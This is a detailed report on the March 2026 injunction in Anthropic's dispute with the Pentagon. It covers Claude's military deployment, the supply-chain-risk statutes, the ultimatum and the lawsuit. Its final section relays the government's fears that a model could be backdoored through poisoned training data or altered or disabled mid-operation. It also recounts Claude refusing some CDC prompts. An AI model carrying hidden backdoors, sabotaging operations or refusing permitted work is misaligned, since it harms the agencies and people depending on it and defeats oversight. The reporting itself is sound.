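# The March 2026 injunction against the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic

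## Background: Claude in the US military and the law on supply chain risk

On 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco blocked three measures that the US government had taken against the AI company Anthropic. One was President Trump's ban on Anthropic's products across every federal agency (the Presidential Directive). Another was Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order that military contractors end all commercial activity with the company (the Hegseth Directive). The third was a formal designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier through whom someone might sabotage or subvert a government system. The government took these measures after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the court papers call the Department of War) use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous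 warfare, the company's two "red lines".

### Claude and its route into the Pentagon

Claude is a large language model, a computer system that learns patterns in language from a huge amount of data and writes replies to users. With access to other software, it can also work as an "agent", carrying out a task over many steps without new instructions at each one. Anthropic began to sell its models in early 2023. Some customers use Claude as it comes, for instance to write and test code. Others build it into their own products, and the government uses some of those products, so a ban on Anthropic's technology reaches well beyond Anthropic's own contracts.

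Models of this kind can depart from their developers' aims or repeat errors in their training data. The risk rises when a model acts with little or no human supervision, as Lin noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). To protect the public version of Claude, Anthropic trains it to follow human values and intentions (known as alignment), runs safeguards that detect and stop activity the company considers harmful, and requires customers to accept a usage policy that contractually limits what they may do with Claude.

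Government agencies first got Claude through other companies' platforms. Anthropic offered two Claude 3 models to the intelligence agencies in a marketplace run by Amazon Web Services (*Expanding access to Claude for government*). In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir, a data analysis company with a large government business, announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software. Palantir hosted the model in an environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation, which allows classified work. The two companies expected officials to use Claude to process large amounts of data, spot patterns, review documents and make faster decisions when time was short.

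From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. Anthropic announced the models that June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) and made them available only to agencies that work in classified environments. According to the announcement, they refused fewer requests involving classified material, better understood intelligence and defense documents, and were more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security work. Claude Gov could analyze documents marked "Top Secret".

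The government vetted the company as this work grew. After 18 months of checks, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, authorized Claude under FedRAMP, the federal program that certifies cloud services, at the highest levels for sensitive but unclassified information. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic described it as a prototype agreement, under which the company would look for uses for AI and build working trial systems fine-tuned (trained further) on Pentagon data. In August the company and the General Services Administration announced a deal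 to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California lawsuit, states that by March 2026 Claude was the frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that the Pentagon used most widely, and the only one on its classified systems. Anthropic had an interest in stressing how much the military relied on it. The vetting, the contracts and the absence of any earlier alarm are not in dispute. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August judgment in the case, Lin found that the Pentagon had identified no potential supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026, three days after Hegseth announced the designation.

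In their briefs, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited an episode from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov. The episode is a fair example of how a vendor's safety choices can get in an agency's way. It is much weaker evidence of sabotage, since Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent.

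### What the usage policy allowed and forbade

Anthropic loosened its usage policy for government customers in stages. The early exceptions allowed lawful foreign intelligence analysis for purposes such as combating human trafficking, detecting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving advance warning of military activity. Anthropic still banned disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, an Anthropic help page, also lists domestic surveillance among the uses that remain forbidden. According to the page, Anthropic decides whether an agency qualifies for an exception by considering the model's suitability for the task, the agency's legal powers, the safeguards in place, the extent of independent and democratic oversight, and the agency's willingness to maintain a dialogue with Anthropic. The Pentagon later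 objected to Anthropic making this decision.

The terms for the Pentagon went further than these public exceptions. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as well as the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they kept both red lines. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the court that since March 2025 the policy had "imposed broad restrictions that would have prohibited" the two uses. His wording suggests general bans that covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, rather than clauses that named them. Anthropic said in a public statement in February 2026 that the two uses had "never been included in our contracts" with the Pentagon. By either account, the limits were already in force when the two sides began negotiating a new deployment in the fall of 2025. The Pentagon's new demand was for "all lawful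 uses", a contract term that would let it use Claude for anything the law permits.

The Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and those partners agreed to the usage policy. Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon "had previously agreed to those same conditions". That was true of a working arrangement that lasted about a year, though at least part of the agreement was made through other companies.

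The policy was also only a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it on the Pentagon and could not directly see how the military used the model. Claude Gov had a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but according to Lin's August judgment, Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not intervene or change the model's behavior. Anthropic therefore had little chance to meddle in a military operation. It also had little to rely on except the Pentagon's promise and whatever caution it had trained into the model, which helps explain why it would not give up two sentences' worth of contract language.

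### Debarment, and why Congress wrote Section 3252

Nobody in the litigation disputed that a government agency can buy from someone else if it dislikes a supplier's terms. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a separate case before the federal appeals court in Washington, states that the Pentagon "may choose its contractors, negotiate its contract terms" and manage its contractors through established procedures.

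The law requires more of the government when it wants to bar a company from future work. The usual tool is debarment, a long-term ban from federal contracting. (A suspension is a shorter ban.) In most cases the government must first notify the contractor, who can then oppose the ban through a formal process. This process exists because a mistaken ban can ruin a business that depends on public contracts.

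Section 3252 of Title 10 is the statute behind the designation that Lin blocked. According to her March order, it grew out of Congress's concern in 2011 that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Pentagon's systems and networks open to attack. A component bought through a long international supply chain might, for example, give a foreign intelligence service hidden access to a weapons system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for carrying out the law described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by "foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements".

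That origin explains why a company gets no warning under Section 3252. In Lin's reading, Congress left out the usual notice and hearing "presumably because most hostile adversaries are foreign actors who lack due process rights". Due process is the constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes something away. Congress instead put checks inside the government and limited the power to certain sensitive systems. On paper, at least, a debarred company loses more business than one excluded under Section 3252, but it can argue its case beforehand.

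### The two statutes side by side

Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth on 4 March 2026, both dated the day before. One invoked Section 3252, and the other invoked Section 4713 of Title 41, which Congress created in December 2018 through the *SECURE Technology Act*, a law meant in part "to provide for Federal acquisition supply chain security". The two statutes overlap a good deal, but much of the litigation concerns their differences. The comparison below follows the official texts in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* and *Title 41—Public Contracts*.

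| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Systems and products | National security systems, and information technology bought for inclusion in them | Information technology generally, including all cloud services; telecommunications; the processing of controlled unclassified information; products with embedded technology |
| Who may use the power | The Secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
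| Warning to the company | None | Notice, then 30 days to respond, unless urgency justifies delay |
| Court | Ordinary federal courts, with an exception for cases where the agency restricts disclosure | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a covered system, at any point from design to maintenance, in order to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade its operation. Congress did not define "adversary", so an American company designated under Section 3252 can argue that it is not one. That argument does not work under Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data ..." a system. "Manipulate" is also arguably a looser word than "subvert", and Section 4713, the later definition, adds the theft of data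 and extends to the retirement of a product.

The purpose of Section 4713 is still open to dispute. Both definitions include sabotage and malice, and Anthropic maintains that Congress meant the newer statute "to thwart intentional sabotage by hostile, anti-American actors". The text gives some support to a reading that covers more than foreign enemies, because it applies to "any person" and a separate clause forbids agencies to exclude an otherwise qualified supplier solely because it has foreign owners. But even if the statute covers domestic suppliers, it may still require bad intent from them.

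The two laws also cover different systems. Section 3252 covers national security systems, such as those the government uses for intelligence activities or for the command and control of forces, and those that are an integral part of a weapon. It also covers technology bought for inclusion in such a system if a loss of integrity in that technology could put the whole system at risk. The Pentagon's rules exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract. Section 4713 covers far more ordinary technology, and civilian agencies can use it, though each agency head acts on the recommendation of that agency's own officials.

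Before using Section 3252, the Secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials, then find in writing that national security requires the exclusion to reduce the risk from the supplier and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The Secretary must also send the relevant committees of Congress a notice that summarizes the risk assessment and discusses which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered and why they were inadequate. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. Much of the California case concerned whether Hegseth had taken these steps.

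Section 4713 has a longer list:

1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action, on the ground that there is a "significant supply chain risk".
2. The agency tells the company about the recommendation and, as far as national security and law enforcement allow, about the information behind it. The company has 30 days to submit evidence and argument against it.
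3. The agency head considers the reply, consults the agency's chief information security officer, and makes the same findings on necessity and on less intrusive measures. The written determination must also set its own scope, which may be a single procurement or a class of them.
4. The agency head notifies congressional committees and leaders.

An agency head can change the order of these steps if "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise" of the power. The agency may then act before notifying the company and Congress, but may delay the notices only as far as the urgent need requires. It has 60 days from the determination to act, and must complete the skipped steps as soon as practicable afterward, including promptly reviewing anything the company submits. Anthropic argued in Washington that Hegseth had skipped the normal steps without qualifying for this exception.

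The exclusions are fairly modest and apply to particular government purchases. Under either statute, an agency can reject a supplier that fails a qualification standard on supply chain risk or scores too low on that factor when it bids. It can also stop a contractor from using the supplier as a subcontractor. Section 4713 also lets an agency find that the supplier is not a "responsible source", the general standard a company must meet to win federal work. Lin pointed out that nothing in Section 3252 lets the Secretary bar a company from other agencies, or make every military contractor cut ties with it regardless of what the contractor does for the Pentagon. Section 4713 has no such provision either; its clause on subcontractors concerns subcontracts "under the contract".

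The two statutes differ most sharply in how courts can review decisions made under them. Section 3252 names no special court, so Anthropic could challenge that designation in San Francisco, near its headquarters, together with its claims against the two directives. However, if the head of the agency formally limits disclosure of the reasons for an exclusion, the statute bars review, including bid protests, the usual way for a company to contest a contract decision. Challenges to actions under Section 4713 must go to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Section 1327 of Title 41 (Public Contracts) of the U.S. Code gives a company 60 days to petition that court, and only the Supreme Court can review the result. The judges may see classified evidence that the company cannot. They can overturn the action if, among other grounds, it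 is arbitrary, violates the Constitution, breaks the required procedures or lacks substantial support in the record. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, which later reached opposite results on the two designations.

### What a preliminary injunction decides

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March 2026 and asked for relief at once, since a lawsuit can take months or years and it said that it was losing business by the day. A preliminary injunction exists for this situation. The Supreme Court calls it "an extraordinary remedy", and to obtain one under the test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) the party that asks for it must show four things:

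- it is likely to succeed on the merits, that is, on its legal claims;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later victory could not undo;
- the balance of equities tips in its favor, which is a comparison of the hardship to each side;
- the injunction is in the public interest.

When the government is the opponent, courts treat the last two as one question, because the government's interest is supposed to be the public's.

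A judge who finds that a party is "likely to succeed" has concluded from the evidence available so far that the party will probably win, and either side may change that assessment later with more documents or better arguments. Lin had little time to review the evidence. The government filed its opposition on 17 March, and with it gave Anthropic the Pentagon's memorandum justifying the designation for the first time. Anthropic replied on 20 March, the government filed a last declaration before the hearing on 24 March, and Lin issued the order two days after the hearing. Because her findings were preliminary, she wrote that the measures were "likely unlawful". The court issued its final rulings on the claims on 27 August, after the government had produced the administrative record, the file of material that was supposed to justify its actions.

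## How a contract dispute became a government-wide ban

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in August 2025 and read the contracts he had inherited. He told the online publication Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic's terms listed 25 pages of prohibited uses, including planning missile or bomb strikes. He thought such a contract would suit an insurance company better than a military, and he blamed Biden officials for signing it, although the $200 million agreement came later, under President Trump. Michael set out to renegotiate with Anthropic and the other three suppliers of AI models, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which had won agreements of the same size that summer.

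Anthropic already had opponents in the administration. In 2025 it lobbied against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and it turned down contractors who wanted to use Claude for federal law enforcement tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win regulations that would hold back its competitors. Anthropic denied the accusation.

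### The GenAI.mil talks

The dispute began that fall, over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the Pentagon's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models. According to the August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" to cover its contractors and subcontractors too. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines.

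Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the point and exchanged draft contract language by email from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be so grave. Amodei wrote on 15 January that these proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Beyond these technical concerns, Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

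Michael's main complaint was about exceptions. He said he spent three months taking Anthropic through one wartime scenario after another, and that it granted an exception for one in which a swarm of drones attacks a sleeping base and only an automated laser can respond in time. The two sides disagree about how Amodei responded to another scenario, in which hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds from their targets. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration, who said Amodei wanted the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every draft it proposed allowed missile defense. Michael later gave the court a similar account of a meeting on 4 December, and told Pirate Wires that 20 people in the room could confirm his version.

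In both accounts, Anthropic was willing to let Claude help shoot down missiles. The two sides dispute whether the permission was standing or required a phone call each time. Michael's broader point holds in either case, because he could not predict every exception that an organization of three million people would need.

Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on 9 January 2026. In the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also told staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum names no company, but it left Michael little room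 to give Anthropic terms that its rivals did not have. Three days later, Hegseth said in a speech that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, Albergotti (2026) took the remark as a jab at Anthropic.

Amodei made his own case publicly in a long essay that January. He discussed the risks of AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons, and called for "bright red lines" against abuses within democracies, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject on 12 February. By then, news stories based on unnamed sources were describing both sides' positions. Michael suspected that Anthropic was leaking the talks to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over customers who disliked Trump. He also resented that the stories focused on the two most frightening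 subjects the two sides had discussed. Amodei complained to Michael about public statements by "senior administration officials".

### The Venezuela raid

In early January US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation and in preparing for it, though Axios could not confirm what the model did. Albergotti wrote that Claude appeared, through Palantir's software, on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, and that it played no meaningful role in the capture.

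The Pentagon was more concerned about a conversation that followed. A senior defense official told Albergotti that someone from Anthropic had discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins. The executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved, and alerted the Pentagon. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said Anthropic had asked about the raid in a way that implied disapproval, because "people were shot." Michael went further, telling Pirate Wires that Anthropic was trying to get classified information and was hinting that it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail that would stop an operation.

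Anthropic called the account false and said that it had talked to partners only in "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That statement does not rule out a conversation. But the Pentagon's version depends on what one listener at Palantir took the speaker to mean, and none of these accounts gives the speaker's words. The court record contains a complaint by Michael that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but according to Lin's August judgment, the record does not show whether the concern was about Claude's performance, the law or morality. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the ban, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

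The alarm inside the Pentagon still seems to have been genuine. With no substitute for Claude on the classified systems, Michael wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a request in "the next fight". He took the worry to Hegseth, and described the result on a podcast as a "whoa moment for the whole leadership", according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). He then approached OpenAI, brought in xAI and pursued Google, intending to give them all the same terms. "I need redundancy," he said. That concern makes sense even if the person from Anthropic asked an innocent question, since a military with one supplier is exposed to that supplier's failures and changes of mind. The natural remedy is to buy from several companies, as Michael was already trying to do.

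### The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses"

By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing all four companies to accept the same clause for both classified and unclassified work. An official told Axios that one of Anthropic's three rivals had agreed and that the other two were showing more flexibility than Anthropic.

Michael explained the principle to reporters that month (*Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, Breaking Defense, 2026). He said that Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write the regulations, and the Pentagon complies. In his view, a company that adds its own limits is making policy without having been elected to do so, and he would not let one "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". He said he wanted guardrails, as long as they were "tuned for military applications", and pointed to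 existing surveillance law and the Pentagon's own rules on autonomy. He also called Anthropic one of America's "national champions" and said he hoped it would succeed.

The Pentagon's practical argument was that nobody could say exactly which uses the red lines prohibited. An administration official told Axios that many uses would fall into a gray area, and that the military could not negotiate each one with Anthropic or risk having Claude block something unexpectedly. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," another official told Albergotti. Albergotti agreed with the Pentagon on this point. He compared Anthropic to a fighter jet maker, which might warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but would not ask the air force to guarantee that no pilot will ever exceed it.

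Michael treated the two red lines differently. He told Pirate Wires that spying on Americans was "not our business", and he found it absurd that AI companies, which buy databases and scrape the internet themselves, should object to the Pentagon buying data. He openly wanted autonomous weapons. His example was Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield with interceptors in orbit, which would have about 90 seconds to tell a warhead from a decoy and fire, too little time for a human. But Anthropic said it would allow missile defense. The example is good evidence that exceptions are tedious to negotiate, but weaker evidence that the red lines had deprived the military of anything it needed.

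### The ultimatum of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February because the Pentagon wanted a decision. He brought his deputy, Steve Feinberg, and Michael, along with the under secretary for acquisition, the chief spokesman and the Pentagon's top lawyer. In Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), a defense official describes the meeting as "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source calls it cordial. Hegseth raised the Palantir conversation, and Amodei denied that Anthropic had voiced any concern about the raid.

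Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, also attended, and the government did not dispute the account she gave the court. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe, insecure or compromised. He ended by giving Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" and threatened two consequences if it refused.

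The first was to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. The second was to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make private companies accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. A senior defense official told Axios that the aim would be to make Anthropic adapt Claude to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards. A defense consultant thought Anthropic might be able to contest this, because the law can speed up supplies of a commercially available product and Claude Gov was arguably custom-built.

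Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. A supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, which is roughly what Michael had feared since the raid. But the second threat would have forced Anthropic's engineers to rework the model against their will, and it would be odd for the Pentagon to rely on that work when it suspected them of sabotage. The threats are easier to understand as bargaining. "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them," a defense official told Axios before the meeting.

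### Amodei's refusal

The Pentagon sent what it called its "best and final" offer, according to *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei publicly rejected it on Thursday 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that private companies do not make military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand.

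His reasons for the two red lines differed. He argued that mass surveillance of Americans was wrong in itself, and that the word "lawful" gave little protection against it because the law had fallen behind. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could automatically combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, for huge numbers of people. This directly answered Michael, whose argument depended on Congress having already drawn the lines in the right places.

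Anthropic refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons because it thought the technology was not ready. Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, and accepted that weapons which select and engage targets with no human involved "may prove critical for our national defense". But he argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the necessary oversight did not yet exist. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Better models could therefore remove much of this objection, but would make the surveillance problem worse.

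Anthropic said it was not walking away from the talks, O'Brien (2026) reported. In a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), Michael answered that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted "to try to personally control the US Military".

### The two directives

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced the Presidential Directive on his platform Truth Social. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon, and ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He said the government would not do business with the company again, and that agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase Claude out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out.

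A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own directive on X and called the decision final. He wrote that Anthropic had given "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and that its real aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic itself was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

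Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited a statute in his post, as Lin noted in the March order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Trump's order cut off Anthropic's federal customers, while Hegseth's affected private ones. As written, Hegseth's order barred a company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude from supplying the military with anything.

Anthropic replied that evening that it had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) promised to challenge any designation in court and told customers that Hegseth had no legal power to extend one beyond work on Pentagon contracts.

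Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. Michael had been talking to the company since the Venezuela scare, and Ma described the result as similar to Anthropic's previous deal. People soon disputed how far its terms differed from Anthropic's red lines. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March, writing that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization had "deserved more deliberation than they got".

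### How the agencies reacted

Federal agencies began complying that Friday evening or over the weekend, before any formal designation existed. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, the AI platform it runs for other agencies, and announced that it "stands with the President". The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub", meaning as a subcontractor, "per POTUS". On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model.

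Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on Monday 2 March that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and by the end of the week its staff had lost access to the models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also belongs to the Energy Department, told the company that it was shutting Claude down. Some agencies were more cautious. Veterans Affairs, for example, only suspended access "until further guidance is received".

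None of these officials had a finding that Claude was dangerous, and most acted on the president's post alone. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage lenders, had no obvious stake in autonomous weapons, but its director announced on X on the first day that it was "terminating all use of Anthropic products".

### The designation and the end of the talks

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, four days after he announced it, and relied on a memorandum Michael had written the day before. The two letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. In the letter invoking Section 3252, Hegseth recited the findings the statute requires. The exclusion took effect immediately and had no end date. The company had thirty days to appeal, but Hegseth gave no facts for it to rebut. He did not mention either directive or explain how an immediate exclusion was consistent with six more months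 of service.

That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract. He wrote that he had reviewed Amodei's latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers, and added, "I think we are very close here". He also said he was running out of time, and apparently attached new contract language. Two days earlier, his memorandum had described Anthropic as a "hostile" party and an "unacceptable" risk. Lin found the email hard to reconcile with the memorandum. The government's lawyers argued that if the Pentagon had wanted to punish Anthropic for its public statements, it would not have kept negotiating after them. The email is consistent with the Pentagon still wanting Claude on its own terms, but much less consistent with the Pentagon expecting Anthropic to sabotage it.

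The emails in the court record end on 4 March. The same day, the news site The Information published an internal memo that Amodei had written to Anthropic's staff hours after the directives. In it he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". He told employees that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had held to its red lines. The government later cited the memo in court as a reason for distrust, but Hegseth could hardly have relied on it, since it became public the day after he signed the designation.

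On 5 March, Amodei (2026) apologized for the post in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He wrote that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and that Anthropic had not leaked it. He regretted its tone, called it out of date, and said that talks with the Pentagon over the previous several days had been productive. He also announced that Anthropic would sue, and tried to reassure customers by pointing out that the letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post and covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

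On the same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, by the start of September. The order applied to all current and future Pentagon contracts with defense companies. Within a week, contractors had three different descriptions of the ban. Hegseth's post forbade any business with Anthropic, his letter concerned national security systems, and the order covered every Pentagon system and contract.

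Ma reported two days later that the military was still using Claude in the US war on Iran, where AI was helping it identify potential targets quickly. Amodei promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, throughout the transition, for as long as the government allowed it.

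## The lawsuit and the Pentagon's case that Anthropic was a risk

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March 2026, five days after it received Hegseth's letters. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review a Section 4713 designation, so the company challenged the Section 4713 letter there. It sued in San Francisco over the Section 3252 letter, the two directives, and the steps that agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. The San Francisco suit named 18 federal bodies, from the Pentagon to the National Endowment for the Arts, and 17 officials, but not Trump.

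### The five claims

In its San Francisco complaint, Anthropic claimed that:

1. Hegseth misused Section 3252. He applied a law about sabotage by an adversary to an American company with no ties to one, skipped steps that Congress required, and gave no rational explanation. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, lets courts strike down an action on any of these grounds.
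2. The government punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. The company counted its public statements, its published usage policy and the arguments it had made to the Pentagon itself.
3. Trump had no legal power to order every agency to stop using the company's products.
4. The government took away Anthropic's business and good name without notice or a hearing, which violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
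5. The agencies imposed a penalty that no law authorized, which another part of the Administrative Procedure Act forbids.

On the first claim, Anthropic argued that the executive branch had already defined "adversary" to mean China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The argument is weakened because the rules it cited define a *foreign* adversary, while Section 3252 refers only to "an adversary".

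Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude, so it had to show that the government had done more than that. For its speech claim, it also had to show the government's motive, and much of its evidence came from officials' own remarks. One unnamed official had said in February that the Pentagon would "make sure they pay a price". Another, whose job was to evaluate supply chain risk, told the news site Defense One that there was "no evidence" of such a risk. Anonymous remarks like these prove little by themselves. Trump spoke on the record, telling Politico that he had fired Anthropic "like dogs, because they shouldn't have done that." But "that" could mean refusing the Pentagon's terms as easily as criticizing them in public, and the speech claim depended on that distinction.

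Anthropic first asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency block that a judge can grant within days. It said that customers were already pausing deals and that it could not recover the lost money from the government afterward. Its chief financial officer estimated that the designation could cut 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars. Lin held a 21-minute video conference on 10 March, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She decided to consider a preliminary injunction instead, to give the government time to respond and herself a fuller record.

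### The Michael Memo

Hegseth had signed the designation on the joint recommendation of the under secretary for acquisition and the Pentagon's chief information officer. They wrote that Anthropic had the "potential" to subvert its own product because it had the ability and the need to update it continuously. They attached a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated 2 March, that gave the reasoning. Michael had led many of the talks with Anthropic, so he knew better than most people at the Pentagon how the company behaved, but he was also judging an opponent in his own negotiation.

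The March order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the Michael Memo at length. The memo's technical argument begins with the difficulty of inspecting an AI model. A model like Claude consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training, and nobody can tell what the model will do just by reading them. Michael called it a "black box". He wrote that someone with privileged access and bad intentions could "subtly poison the training data", which means adding examples that teach the model to misbehave in certain situations. The finished model might then contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also feared that Anthropic could disable the software, or change its guardrails and weights without the Pentagon's consent. He warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

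The government's lawyers argued in their brief that Anthropic might disable Claude or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during a military operation if it felt that someone was crossing its red lines. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted the brief in a report from the AFP news agency.

Any AI supplier could in principle do such things, so Michael also had to explain why Anthropic might. He wrote that the risk grew during the negotiations from a "potentially manageable" business matter to an "unacceptable national security threat". In his account, it rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He wrote that Anthropic then used the talks for its own public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and that its leaders finally questioned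 the use of Claude in a military operation that Anthropic's existing contract clearly allowed.

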